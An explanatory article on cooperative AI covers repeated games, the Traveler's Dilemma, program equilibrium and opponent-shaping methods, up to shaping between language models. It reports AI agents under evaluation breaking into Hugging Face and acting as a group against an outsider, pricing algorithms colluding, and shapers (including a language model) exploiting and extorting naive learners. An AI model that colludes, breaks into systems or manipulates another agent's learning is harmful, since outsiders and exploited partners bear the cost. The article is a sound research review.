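# Cooperation methods for AI agents that are unlike human ones, and whether they hold up when people are among the players

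## The thesis that AI agents may cooperate better by being unlike people

Cooperative AI is a field of AI research on how agents with partly conflicting interests can improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines the field broadly to include machines, people and mixtures of the two. In much of the field, researchers take human cooperation as the model and try to give machines people's abilities to understand one another, talk, make promises and build institutions.

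A smaller body of work starts from things that software can do and people cannot, such as showing its code to a partner, running in many copies at once, or simulating the partner before dealing with it. In a January 2022 seminar talk, *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argued that such differences could let AI agents avoid failures that trap people. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) turned the idea into a research agenda built on basic game theory.

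### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeatedly

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the partner does (5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each instead of 1.

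This changes when the players meet round after round. Suppose each player values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, where γ (the discount factor) lies between 0 and 1. The grim trigger strategy cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. Against it, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1−γ), while defecting at once is worth 5 + γ/(1−γ), since the defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when γ ≥ 1/2, so two players this patient who both use grim trigger are in equilibrium and never defect.

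Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, is more forgiving. It did famously well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. But a player can exploit its forgiveness by defecting, cooperating for one round at a payoff of 0 to restore the partner's cooperation, and then defecting again, for a total of 5/(1−γ²). Tit for tat deters this pattern only when γ ≥ 2/3.

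The general result is the folk theorem (really a family of theorems): if players are patient enough, almost any average payoffs that the game allows can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold them to. In this game, that minimum is 1 per round. Constant cooperation meets the condition, with 3 each. So does an arrangement in which one player always cooperates while the other defects every second round. The first player averages 1.5 and the second 4, and the first accepts this because the threatened alternative is 1. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

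With so many equilibria, players face the problem of equilibrium selection, or which one they will settle on. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that if each player acts on the equilibrium they slightly prefer, the result may be neither an equilibrium nor good.

Laboratory results are consistent with this. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled experiments on the repeated game and found that people cooperate more when an equilibrium can support cooperation, but that such an equilibrium does not guarantee it. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, by the same economists, found that when no equilibrium supports cooperation, it falls to low levels as players gain experience. Individuals vary a good deal. *Facing the Grim Truth* notes that some people cooperate even in a single round, while a significant share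 always defect in repeated games where grim trigger would have sustained cooperation.

Outside such simple games, people have more ways to cooperate. They cooperate with those who cooperate, and reputation extends this to strangers. Reputation needs a social norm, which *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* describes as two rules, one for how to treat people of good or bad standing and one for how their actions change that standing. Research reviewed in *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action* also shows high levels of cooperation once partners can tell each other what they intend.

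### The argument and its missing premise

Conitzer's talk and the later agenda share an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. AI agents that are each well aligned with human goals can still end up in a terrible equilibrium.
2. The remedies people use against such outcomes have limits.
3. AI agents can have properties that people lack, such as readable code, copies, and behaviour that a partner can simulate.
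4. These properties create better equilibria.

The conclusion is that designers should consider agents that are "fundamentally unlike strategic human agents", as Conitzer (2022) put it in *New Directions in Cooperative AI*. He warned that many of researchers' intuitions about games, decisions and even beliefs fail for such agents.

Conitzer and Oesterheld support the claim about aligned agents with a small example. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its overall quality q is the lower of the two numbers. Humanity cares only about q. Each agent cares about q plus a bonus of 4, which goes to whichever agent chose the lower number and is split if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9.

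That outcome is unstable. Against a partner at 7, an agent does better at 6, because the service drops by only 1 while the agent gets the full bonus, for a total of 10. No expectation about the partner makes 7 the best choice. Once both agents rule it out, 6 is the highest number left, and the same reasoning rules out 6, then 5, and so on down to 0. There, neither agent can go lower, and moving up forfeits the bonus. Each gets 2, the service is worthless, and this is the only equilibrium. Economists call the game the Traveler's Dilemma, after Kaushik Basu's 1994 story of two travellers who claim compensation for identical lost luggage.

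The agents here are not badly misaligned, since their payoffs never differ from q by more than 4. Adding more quality levels can make the bonus arbitrarily small relative to the stakes without changing the equilibrium. In a version from Conitzer's slides with levels from 0 to 100, the agents could get 111 each, but the only equilibrium gives them 11 each.

People often don't play the equilibrium. According to Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2014), a teaching page on the experiments of Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt, people's choices can be far from the equilibrium when the bonus is small and converge to it when the bonus is large. A small bonus means the players' interests are almost perfectly aligned, which is when the bad equilibrium is most alarming but also when people tend to avoid it. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect machines to do worse, since typical learning algorithms that track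 only their own payoff would converge to the bad equilibrium. In his slides, Conitzer asks whether designers should copy human cognitive limits if those limits prevent some tragedies. That would be a reason to make agents more like people, and the argument for making them unlike people does not rule it out.

Newer work with language models supports the broader point that a group of aligned agents may not be aligned as a whole. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote strategies for social dilemmas under either a selfish or a collective instruction. The study then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and instruction earned more. In larger groups, the population drifted to equilibria with low welfare, where selfish strategies dominated. Because the models were instructed to write the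 selfish strategies, the result shows what competition between users selects, but is little evidence of what the models would do without such instructions.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave consulting tasks to single agents and to teams of agents, all running Claude Opus 4.1, and used a seven-point scale to score the proposals against the model's published behaviour guidelines. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams, and 2.27 points higher when the researchers excluded outright refusals. The agents in each team shared a goal, so their interests did not conflict. But they worked on narrow sub-problems and lost sight of the ethical constraints on the whole task, a failure that better equilibria would not fix.

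The case against the human remedies is more mixed. Repetition cannot help in a game that happens only once, such as Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of nuclear war. Even in repeated games, cooperation can be fragile. Textbook models assume that everyone sees a defection at once, but in Moon and Conitzer's *Maximal Cooperation in Repeated Games on Social Networks*, the news spreads gradually from neighbour to neighbour. This delay makes cooperation harder to sustain. With the payoffs above, if a defector collects 5 for k rounds before punishment begins, cooperation holds only when γᵏ ≥ 1/2. The discount factor γ must therefore be at least 0.5 for k = 1, about 0.79 for k = 3, and about 0.87 for k = 5.

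Moon and Conitzer proved that each such network has a single largest set of agents who can keep cooperating forever, and they computed this set on random networks. As they gradually varied the benefit of cooperation and the discount factor, the set jumped from everyone to no one, with little in between. This is probably because an agent who stops finding cooperation worthwhile gives its neighbours less reason to cooperate, and they drop out in turn.

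It is less clear that human communities behave this way. The model's players calculate perfectly, whereas *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action* cites evidence that people cooperate at about the same rate in groups of 100 as in groups of four. The sudden switch may therefore be a more realistic risk for machines that rely on human remedies than for people who do.

Software can be read, copied and simulated. *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) describes two self-driving cars of the same make that meet on the road and can each drive aggressively or defensively. Because both run the same algorithm, they are sure to make the same choice. The paper also treats an agent's memory and boundaries as design choices. For example, a fleet of cars can share all its data, or each car can erase its records when it changes owner. *Identity, Incentives,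 and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) adds that developers can branch and fine-tune agents, so an agent may meet others with any degree of similarity to itself.

Current AI systems are only partly readable. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) contrasts code that a language model writes and submits, which a partner can inspect and test, with the model's own neural weights, which are opaque. A partner can learn from the submitted program what that program will do, but not how the model that wrote it will behave elsewhere.

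Such properties could make better equilibria possible in several ways. When two programs can read each other's code, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a single round, which researchers call program equilibrium. Near-copies can reason that they will probably choose alike. An agent that might be running inside its partner's simulation has a reason to behave well. Opponent shaping, in which an agent acts so as to change what another player learns to do, can steer learners away from mutual defection. The theory is firm for code-reading. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes programs that provably cooperate in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cannot be exploited, and need not be copies of one another.

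Even when a cooperative equilibrium exists, agents may not reach it. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms settle on mutual defection both in repeated games and in games between programs, so equilibrium selection is still a problem with the new methods. In a later talk, *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), Conitzer called code-reading "very theoretical and probably very brittle".

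The argument also needs an unstated fifth premise, that the other players have these properties too. The agenda's examples satisfy it by construction. Both charitable funds in its code-reading example run open-source AI, the twin in its Prisoner's Dilemma is a copy or close to one, and the players in its simulation example can each run the other. A person has no source code to show, no duplicate, and no way to let a partner run them in advance. The premise can also fail between machines, for instance when two companies keep their agents closed to each other. Opponent shaping requires only a partner who learns, so it could work on people, though they may not welcome it.

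This gap limits how widely Conitzer's conclusion applies but does not refute it. His 2022 abstract concerns systems that deal with each other directly, "with little or no potential for human mediation", and the fifth premise will often hold for such systems.

### What counts as unlike human cooperation

Here, a method counts as unlike human ones when it depends on a property that software can have fully and people have only slightly or not at all. The difference is one of degree. People read faces and sign contracts, which is a weak form of letting others read one's code. Siblings and old colleagues predict each other well, and a careful negotiator rehearses the other side's replies. So Conitzer and Oesterheld arrange their methods in a rough order, from those that make sense for people to those that seem far-fetched for them.

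Disarmament sits near the middle of that order. Two countries can destroy warheads in alternating, verified steps, each continuing because the other does. Conitzer showed in his slides that programs can disarm in a Prisoner's Dilemma by taking turns adding lines of code. In an example with the payoffs used here, each new line makes its program cooperate with probability 30 per cent and otherwise passes control to the next line. If a player adds no line after the partner's first, the partner also stops and defects with the remaining probability, so the player gets at most 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2. If both keep adding lines, each player's expected payoff approaches 3. The logic is the same as with warheads, but a person would struggle to make a 30 per cent commitment that others could verify.

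### Mixed populations and four tests of trust

A mixed population is a set of players made up of people and AI agents of different designs, who cannot choose which type they meet. Dafoe and colleagues give an example from road traffic, in which a self-driving car has to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it, respond to a police officer's wave, and travel in close convoy with a car that runs another brand's driving software. The car cannot limit its encounters to copies of itself. Four tests help to decide whether a method of cooperation can be trusted in a mixed population.

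The agent must not be easy to exploit. Against a partner who always defects, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 in every round, while tit for tat earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each round after that. Resisting exploitation protects others besides the agent's owner, because partners who discover that they can earn 5 every round by defecting have little reason to cooperate.

The person must also do no worse than with a plain reciprocator, such as tit for tat, so an agent that is hard to exploit can still fail by exploiting the person. A person who cooperates steadily with tit for tat earns 3 per round. The lopsided arrangement described earlier, in which one side defects every second round, fails this test if the person is the one who always cooperates. The person then averages 1.5 per round, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection and may even be rational to accept, but is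 half of what they would have earned with tit for tat.

Cooperation should survive a change in who is present. Willis and colleagues tested this in groups of 4 to 256 agents by replacing collective strategies with selfish ones, a few at a time, and measuring how welfare held up. In a mixed population, the newcomer might equally be a person or an unfamiliar model. An agent's reason for cooperating then matters a great deal, even though agents with different reasons can look identical until something changes. Perrault and Wilder observe that an agent that helps copies of itself because they share its goals should stop when their interests diverge, while one that cares about the group for its own sake should continue.

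Finally, the cooperation must not harm outsiders. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge in a footnote that some cooperation is unwelcome, such as collusion between pricing algorithms, which solves the sellers' dilemma but makes customers pay more. Dafoe and colleagues list exclusion and coercion among the harms that cooperative skill can bring. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were much like one another broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while under evaluation. Perrault and Wilder note that some of the agents appeared to sacrifice their own chances of success to help the group. That would be exemplary behaviour in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but here the group was acting against an outsider.

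## Opponent shaping: acting on how another agent learns

When an AI agent's partner is still learning, each of the agent's moves has two effects. It earns a payoff now, and it changes what the partner learns to do later. Opponent shaping means choosing one's behaviour with the second effect in mind. ("Opponent" is the field's word for any other player, including one the agent hopes to cooperate with.)

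### Predicting a partner and changing one

In opponent modelling, an older and more modest idea, an agent watches another player, predicts what it will do, and picks the best response. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) describes methods that model a player's policy (its rule for choosing moves), its intentions, or its beliefs about what others believe. None of these methods is designed to influence how the other player learns.

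Prediction alone cannot bring about cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose an agent knows that its partner will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating earns 3q on average, while defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + q, which is positive for every q and largest when the partner is certain to cooperate. Even an agent with a perfect model of its partner does better by defecting.

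In the repeated game, a good model of its partner can lead an agent to cooperate, but only if the partner already reciprocates. An agent that knows its partner always defects will defect too, and its model gives it no way to end the mutual defection.

### Why two naive learners usually defect

A naive learner improves its own payoff while treating the other player as fixed. After each batch of games, it calculates which small change to its policy would raise its payoff fastest (the gradient gives the direction of this change) and makes that change. Standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, works this way.

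A small example shows what goes wrong. Two agents play the repeated game and care about their average payoff per round. The first cooperates with probability x if its partner cooperated in the previous round, and with probability y if its partner defected. The second cooperates with probability q regardless. If p is the first agent's overall rate of cooperation, the average payoffs are

V₁ = 1 − p + 4q − pq for the first agent, and

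V₂ = 1 − q + 4p − pq for the second.

Let x, y and q all start at 0.5. Raising x or y lowers the first agent's payoff at a rate of 0.75, and raising q lowers the second agent's payoff at a rate of 1.5. So both agents begin to cooperate less.

If the agents take steps of equal size, y falls faster than x for a while, which makes the first agent slightly reciprocal by accident, and q briefly recovers. But the first agent treats q as fixed, so rewarding the partner's cooperation seems only to lower its own payoff, and it keeps reducing x. Once y is 0 and x is below 0.25, the partner no longer gains by cooperating, and both agents end up defecting.

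Foerster, Chen and colleagues found the same in simulations in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Their agents had five adjustable probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each combination of moves in the previous round. Each player got −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the other got −3. Over 50 training runs from random starting points, pairs of naive learners ended with an average of −1.98 per round, which is almost total defection. Tit for tat was available to them and would have been an equilibrium.

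### LOLA, step by step

To fix this, Foerster and colleagues proposed LOLA, short for "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness", the title of their paper. Let θ₁ be the numbers that define the agent's policy and θ₂ those that define its partner's. In the example above, θ₁ is the pair x and y, and θ₂ is q. Each player's expected payoff, V₁ or V₂, depends on both policies.

A naive learner changes θ₁ by δ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where ∇₁V₁ is the direction of change in θ₁ that raises V₁ fastest and δ is the step size.

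LOLA assumes that the partner is a naive learner and will take such a step next, changing θ₂ by η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂), where η is the partner's step size. This step depends on θ₁, because what pays for the partner depends on how the agent responds to it. So instead of maximising its payoff against the partner's present policy, the agent maximises its payoff against the policy the partner will have after learning:

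V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)).

If the partner's step is small, a first-order expansion gives approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + η(∇₂V₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁.

The added part is large when the partner's learning moves it in a direction that also helps the agent. Taking the gradient with respect to θ₁ then gives the LOLA update:

δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the naive learner's. The second is the shaping term, and it multiplies two quantities. One, ∇₂V₁, measures how much a change in the partner's policy would help the agent. The other, ∇₁∇₂V₂, measures how a change in the agent's policy would redirect the partner's learning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the partner's cooperation helps the agent, so the term rewards changes that teach the partner to cooperate. (A full derivative would have a further term, since ∇₂V₁ also depends on θ₁. Foerster and colleagues dropped it to concentrate on the shaping effect.)

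In the example, with x, y and q at 0.5, a rise in the partner's cooperation increases V₁ at a rate of 3.5. Raising x makes cooperation more attractive to the partner, which increases the partner's gradient at a rate of 3. Raising y rewards the partner for defecting, which lowers the gradient at a rate of 4. The shaping term is 3.5 × 3η = 10.5η for x and −14η for y. After adding the naive term of −0.75 to each, x rises whenever η is above about 0.07, while y falls faster than it would without shaping.

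The agent is moving towards x = 1 and y = 0, which is tit for tat. Against tit for tat, V₂ increases with q at a rate of 3 − 2q. This rate is positive for every q, so a naive partner learns to cooperate fully.

The mechanism works only when the game is repeated. In a one-shot game, the agent cannot make its move depend on what the partner did, so it can only adjust its overall rate of cooperation. Raising that rate makes defection more tempting to the partner, who gains 2 by defecting rather than cooperating against a cooperator, but only 1 against a defector. With these payoffs, the shaping term therefore pushes the agent even further towards defection.

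In the repeated game, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit for tat and averaged −1.06 per round. In separate runs that paired a LOLA agent with a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, who got −1.99 each, but the LOLA agent gained more.

### Where LOLA breaks down

LOLA needs the partner's policy parameters, payoffs and learning rule, which few partners would hand over. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating the parameters from the partner's moves in the Coin Game, where two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. With the true parameters, about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. With estimated parameters,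 this fell to about 60 per cent, where 50 would mean that colour made no difference. The agents using estimates still had to know the partner's payoffs and assume a learning rule.

LOLA also has computational problems. It looks only one learning step ahead, and its second derivatives are noisy when an agent must estimate them from samples of play. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, note that the computation required grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules LOLA out for language models.

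A deeper problem appears when both players use LOLA, because each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. This does little harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Lu and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents scored −1.09 each. They also tested the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1 at the other's expense, but if neither swerves, both lose 100. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because each went straight to teach the other to swerve.

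Assuming that the partner also uses LOLA leads to an endless regress, because the partner could then make the same assumption about the agent. Foerster and colleagues tried one more level of this reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The higher-level agent gained no advantage against an ordinary LOLA agent, and both players did slightly worse than two ordinary LOLA agents playing each other.

### Shaping with less information

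Lu and colleagues developed M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), which does without the calculus used in earlier methods. It treats the learning process as a second, slower game. In each move of the slower game, the agent chooses a policy for the next episode of the ordinary game, and its payoff is what it earns in that episode. The partner then updates its policy by its own method, and the agent chooses again. Across 100 such moves, the agent can learn by trial and error that a policy that earns less now makes the partner more cooperative later.

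M-FOS needs neither the partner's payoffs nor a formula for how the partner learns. In simple games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, it receives the partner's complete policy from the previous episode. It had to work from observed play only in the Coin Game.

With the same payoffs as in the LOLA experiments, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, better than it would have done under mutual cooperation. The naive learner averaged −2.14, worse than if both had always defected. M-FOS played tit for tat until its partner had become cooperative, then alternated between defection and something close to extortion. An extortion strategy takes most of the gain while keeping cooperation the partner's best reply. The partner improved in small steps, too slowly to keep up with these changes.

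Two M-FOS agents got −1.01 each, close to full cooperation, probably in large part because of their training schedule. When two such agents learn independently, they are unstable and depend heavily on where they start, so Lu and colleagues first trained them against naive learners and gradually switched to pairing them with each other. The problem of equilibrium selection therefore comes back in the slower game, where the designers resolved it through the training schedule.

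M-FOS's games against LOLA show how much such choices matter. When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best performers, it exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. When they used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with the same game and goal, the two cooperated almost fully, scoring −1.03 and −1.02.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent even less information. The agent, SHAPER, is a single neural network with a memory, and it sees only what happens in its own games. The memory lasts from one episode to the next, so it holds both what the partner did earlier in the current episode, which reciprocity requires, and how the partner has changed between episodes, which reveals how the partner learns.

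To test whether the longer memory mattered, Khan and colleagues stopped the partner's learning after two episodes. SHAPER averaged −0.8 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while a version whose memory reset after every episode averaged −1.25. SHAPER defected against a partner that had stopped learning, even if the partner was cooperating, which is the sensible selfish choice because cooperating was only a way to teach the partner.

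SHAPER exploited naive learners even more than M-FOS had. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it averaged −0.1 and its partner −2.8, close to the worst possible score of −3. But both players gained in a grid-world version of the game. In that version, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the coins an agent holds determine how likely it is to cooperate when the two meet. SHAPER took most of the "defect" coins early, so its partner learned to play mainly with "cooperate" coins. SHAPER earned 22.44 per episode and its partner 21.49, compared with 5.56 each for two naive learners.

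An agent can score highly without shaping its opponent. Khan and colleagues found that in the Coin Game an experienced agent could grab every coin before a newcomer reached it, leaving the newcomer nothing to learn from.

Advantage Alignment returns to an explicit formula. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the partner learns to maximise its own return, and that it chooses actions with higher expected value more often, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of that value. The formula uses the "advantage" of an action, which is how much better the action is than the player's average from the same position.

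An ordinary learner reinforces an action in proportion to its own advantage at that moment, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

A₁ + βγ × S × A₂

instead. S is the discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages, A₂ is the partner's advantage from the present actions, γ is the discount factor, and β reflects how strongly the partner favours better-paying actions.

Suppose cooperating now would leave the agent worse off by 1 and the partner better off by 3, and let βγ be 0.5. If the recent past has gone well for the agent, with S = 2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, and the agent becomes more likely to cooperate. If it has gone badly, with S = −2, the total is −4, and the agent becomes less likely to cooperate. The agent therefore reciprocates, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma Duque and colleagues obtained a policy that closely resembled tit for tat. They also proved that, under certain conditions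 on how the policies are represented, LOLA's shaping term is a product of advantages of the same kind. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups that adds up one such term for each other player.

The method doesn't need the partner's parameters, but it does need the partner's rewards to estimate A₂. Duque and colleagues therefore made both sides' valuations public in a bargaining experiment, so that Advantage Alignment wouldn't have an unfair edge over ordinary learners.

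That experiment also shows a weakness of training agents to maximise both players' total payoff. Agents trained that way did well with each other, but selfish learners exploited them, and they never learned to retaliate. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by a partner that always defected. In a harder test, seven agents harvested apples that regrow only if other apples remain nearby. With five copies of an Advantage Alignment agent and two exploiters, the best of ten training runs scored 1.63, compared with at most 0.94 for the alternatives.

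There are two reasons for caution. First, Duque and colleagues proved that the extra term vanishes when both players are already in a Nash equilibrium, which they present as a guarantee of stability. But permanent defection is also an equilibrium, so the method cannot move a pair out of it once they have reached it. Second, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, found no released code for the Prisoner's Dilemma result, rebuilt the method themselves, and failed to reproduce the result in any of six training runs. They did not test the bargaining or harvesting results.

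### A learned rule that sees only its own games

Lee and colleagues built a shaper called DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping). A neural network learns the rule DUOS uses to train a separate policy, whereas researchers designed LOLA's learning rule by hand. In use, DUOS gets no information about the partner except its moves.

| Method | What it must know about the partner in use | What else it requires |
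|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Policy (exact or estimated), payoffs and learning rule | Second derivatives |
| M-FOS | Full policy in simple games; moves and rewards in the Coin Game | Long training against partners that learn |
| SHAPER | Observed moves only | Long training against partners that learn |
| Advantage Alignment | Rewards while it is learning; none once training stops | A partner that favours better-paying actions |
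| DUOS | Observed moves only | Long training that does use information about partners |

DUOS starts each "lifetime" with a random policy and plays a series of 20-round matches. After every match, the rule adjusts the agent's tendency to cooperate in each of five situations (the first round and the four combinations of previous moves). For each situation, it uses how often the situation arose, how often the partner cooperated there, the agent's own probability of cooperating, and the agent's average reward. It also uses the agent's own payoff table and a memory of earlier matches.

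Lee and colleagues trained the rule to earn as much as possible over lifetimes of 100 matches. They added small random variations to the changes it made, and reinforced the variations from lifetimes that went better than others against the same partner. This avoids differentiating through any player's learning. In the first phase, copies of the agent and naive learners each had 40 per cent of the weight, while partners that almost always cooperated and partners that almost always defected each had 10 per cent. In a second phase, they repeatedly trained new agents to exploit the rule and added them to the mix.

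They then ran a round-robin tournament in each of five games. The Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, had nine entrants, including SHAPER, M-FOS and a version of LOLA that estimates its partner's policy. Each pairing ran for 128 lifetimes of 50 matches. An entrant's score was its own average reward, excluding games against a copy of itself. Some rivals had more information than DUOS. M-FOS and the naive learner, for example, saw their partner's actual policy.

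DUOS came first in the Prisoner's Dilemma with 2.18 per round, ahead of LOLA with 1.96, although it earned less than its partner in six of its eight pairings. Much of its lead came from its pairing with the naive learner, where it earned 3.96 per round. Without that pairing, its average drops to 1.93, still the highest, with LOLA at 1.83. DUOS also had the best average across all five games, but only four methods played all five.

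DUOS's results in the other games were less impressive. In Stag Hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag, while a hunter who goes for hare gets less but doesn't depend on the other. DUOS played it with the rule it had learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma and came fifth of seven. It earned more than each of its partners, but in this game a player does that by hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, which gives up the larger joint payoff. A rule trained on Stag Hunt itself came second of six, where the transferred rule had come fourth.

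DUOS came third of five in the Coin Game, and it was not really shaping its opponents. In that game, the rule could only scale an ordinary learning step up or down, and it ended up leaving the step almost unchanged.

DUOS's behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends strongly on its partner. Against a naive learner, both sides at first cooperated in about half of the rounds. By the end, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent. At those rates, DUOS earns about 4.4 per round and the naive learner less than 0.6. Over the whole lifetime, the naive learner averaged 0.90 per round, below the 1 it would get from permanent mutual defection.

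To check that this was shaping, Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated only 14.1 per cent of the time. The earlier cooperation therefore came from DUOS changing its policy between matches, which kept the naive learner adjusting to a policy that was about to change.

DUOS cooperated with a copy of itself in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds. It also cooperated with versions of itself from separate training runs, so the copies need not be exact. DUOS can identify its partner only from how the partner plays.

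When DUOS trained with its copy, Lee and colleagues credited each of them with the average of their two payoffs. Against everyone else, DUOS trained on its own payoff alone. With averaged payoffs, a lone defection is worth 2.5 to each copy and mutual cooperation is worth 3, so there is no dilemma. Cooperation between copies was largely part of the training goal, and it would be too generous to read this result as two selfish shapers discovering that cooperation pays.

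In the tournament, shapers of different designs usually did badly together, which matters for mixed populations. Mutual cooperation would have earned each agent 3 per round, but SHAPER and M-FOS earned about 1.4 each, DUOS and M-FOS earned 1.73 and 2.00, and even the most successful such pairing, DUOS and LOLA, earned only 2.58 and 2.76. The second phase of training, against exploiters, made DUOS much harder to exploit in Matching Pennies, a game of pure conflict, but Lee and colleagues found no clear improvement in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

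By the tests of trust set out earlier, DUOS resists exploitation well but treats a naive partner worse than a plain reciprocator would. Against tit for tat, the same kind of learner would have learned to cooperate and scored close to 3 per round.

### Shaping between language models

All the agents so far were small networks trained from scratch. Language models start with habits from human text and from their developers' training, but Piche and colleagues found that these habits don't protect them from mutual defection. The researchers trained several open models with standard reinforcement learning, each on its own reward, and the models started out cooperative but ended up with greedy strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers called the two actions A and B to stop the models from recognising the game.

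Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, asked whether one language model could shape another. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts the approach of M-FOS and SHAPER to models that read text. Before each move, the shaper's prompt gives the latest pair of moves and a running count of each combination, such as how many times both players cooperated. The count continues across five episodes of 20 rounds. The partner updates its weights after each episode, but the shaper updates only after all five. This lets the shaper learn how its play affects the partner's learning.

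Both players were copies of Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters, a very small model by current standards. The payoffs were 4 for a lone defector, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. Two naive learners ended up with 1 each. When one player was a shaper, it averaged 3.96 and its partner 0.10, which means the partner was cooperating almost all the time while the shaper defected. The shaper first cooperated less, then held steady for a time to keep the partner cooperative, and then gradually stopped cooperating altogether.

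Results were similar when the partner began with a 75, 50 or 25 per cent chance of cooperating. The extra information in the prompt was not enough to explain these results, because both players still ended up with 1 when Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a similar count that restarted with each episode.

The same method could also help both players. In Stag Hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hunting hare, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, both players learned to hunt stag and got about 3.96 each. The shaper and its partner both benefited from the same outcome, and the shaper helped them coordinate on it.

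In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation required changing the shaper's payoffs. Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the partner's payoffs alone. The partner could still earn more in a single round by defecting, but the shaper taught it to cooperate. The shaper earned 5.88 and the partner 2.86. This is good evidence that a shaper that favors cooperation can lead a selfish learner to cooperate, but it is no evidence that a selfish shaper would want to.

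How one makes a shaper well disposed also matters. Rewarding it with the sum of both players' payoffs moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the partner defects. An agent that maximizes this sum has no reason to punish defection, because the payoffs total 4 when one player defects and only 2 when both do.

Piche and colleagues got cooperation without changing the game's payoffs. They adapted Advantage Alignment to language models and trained each model against itself and a store of its earlier versions. Training used both players' rewards, but the finished model acts only on what it can observe. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and two bargaining games, the resulting agents cooperated with each other and punished greedy partners. The researchers then froze one of these agents and trained a naive learner against it. The learner failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation,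 much as the naive partner does against tit for tat in the worked example.

One likely reason for the difference from ShapeLLM is that ShapeLLM learned against naive learners, which are easy to exploit, while the Advantage Alignment agents learned against partners that were also learning to reciprocate. M-FOS fits the same pattern, since it exploited naive learners but cooperated with other M-FOS agents after training with them.

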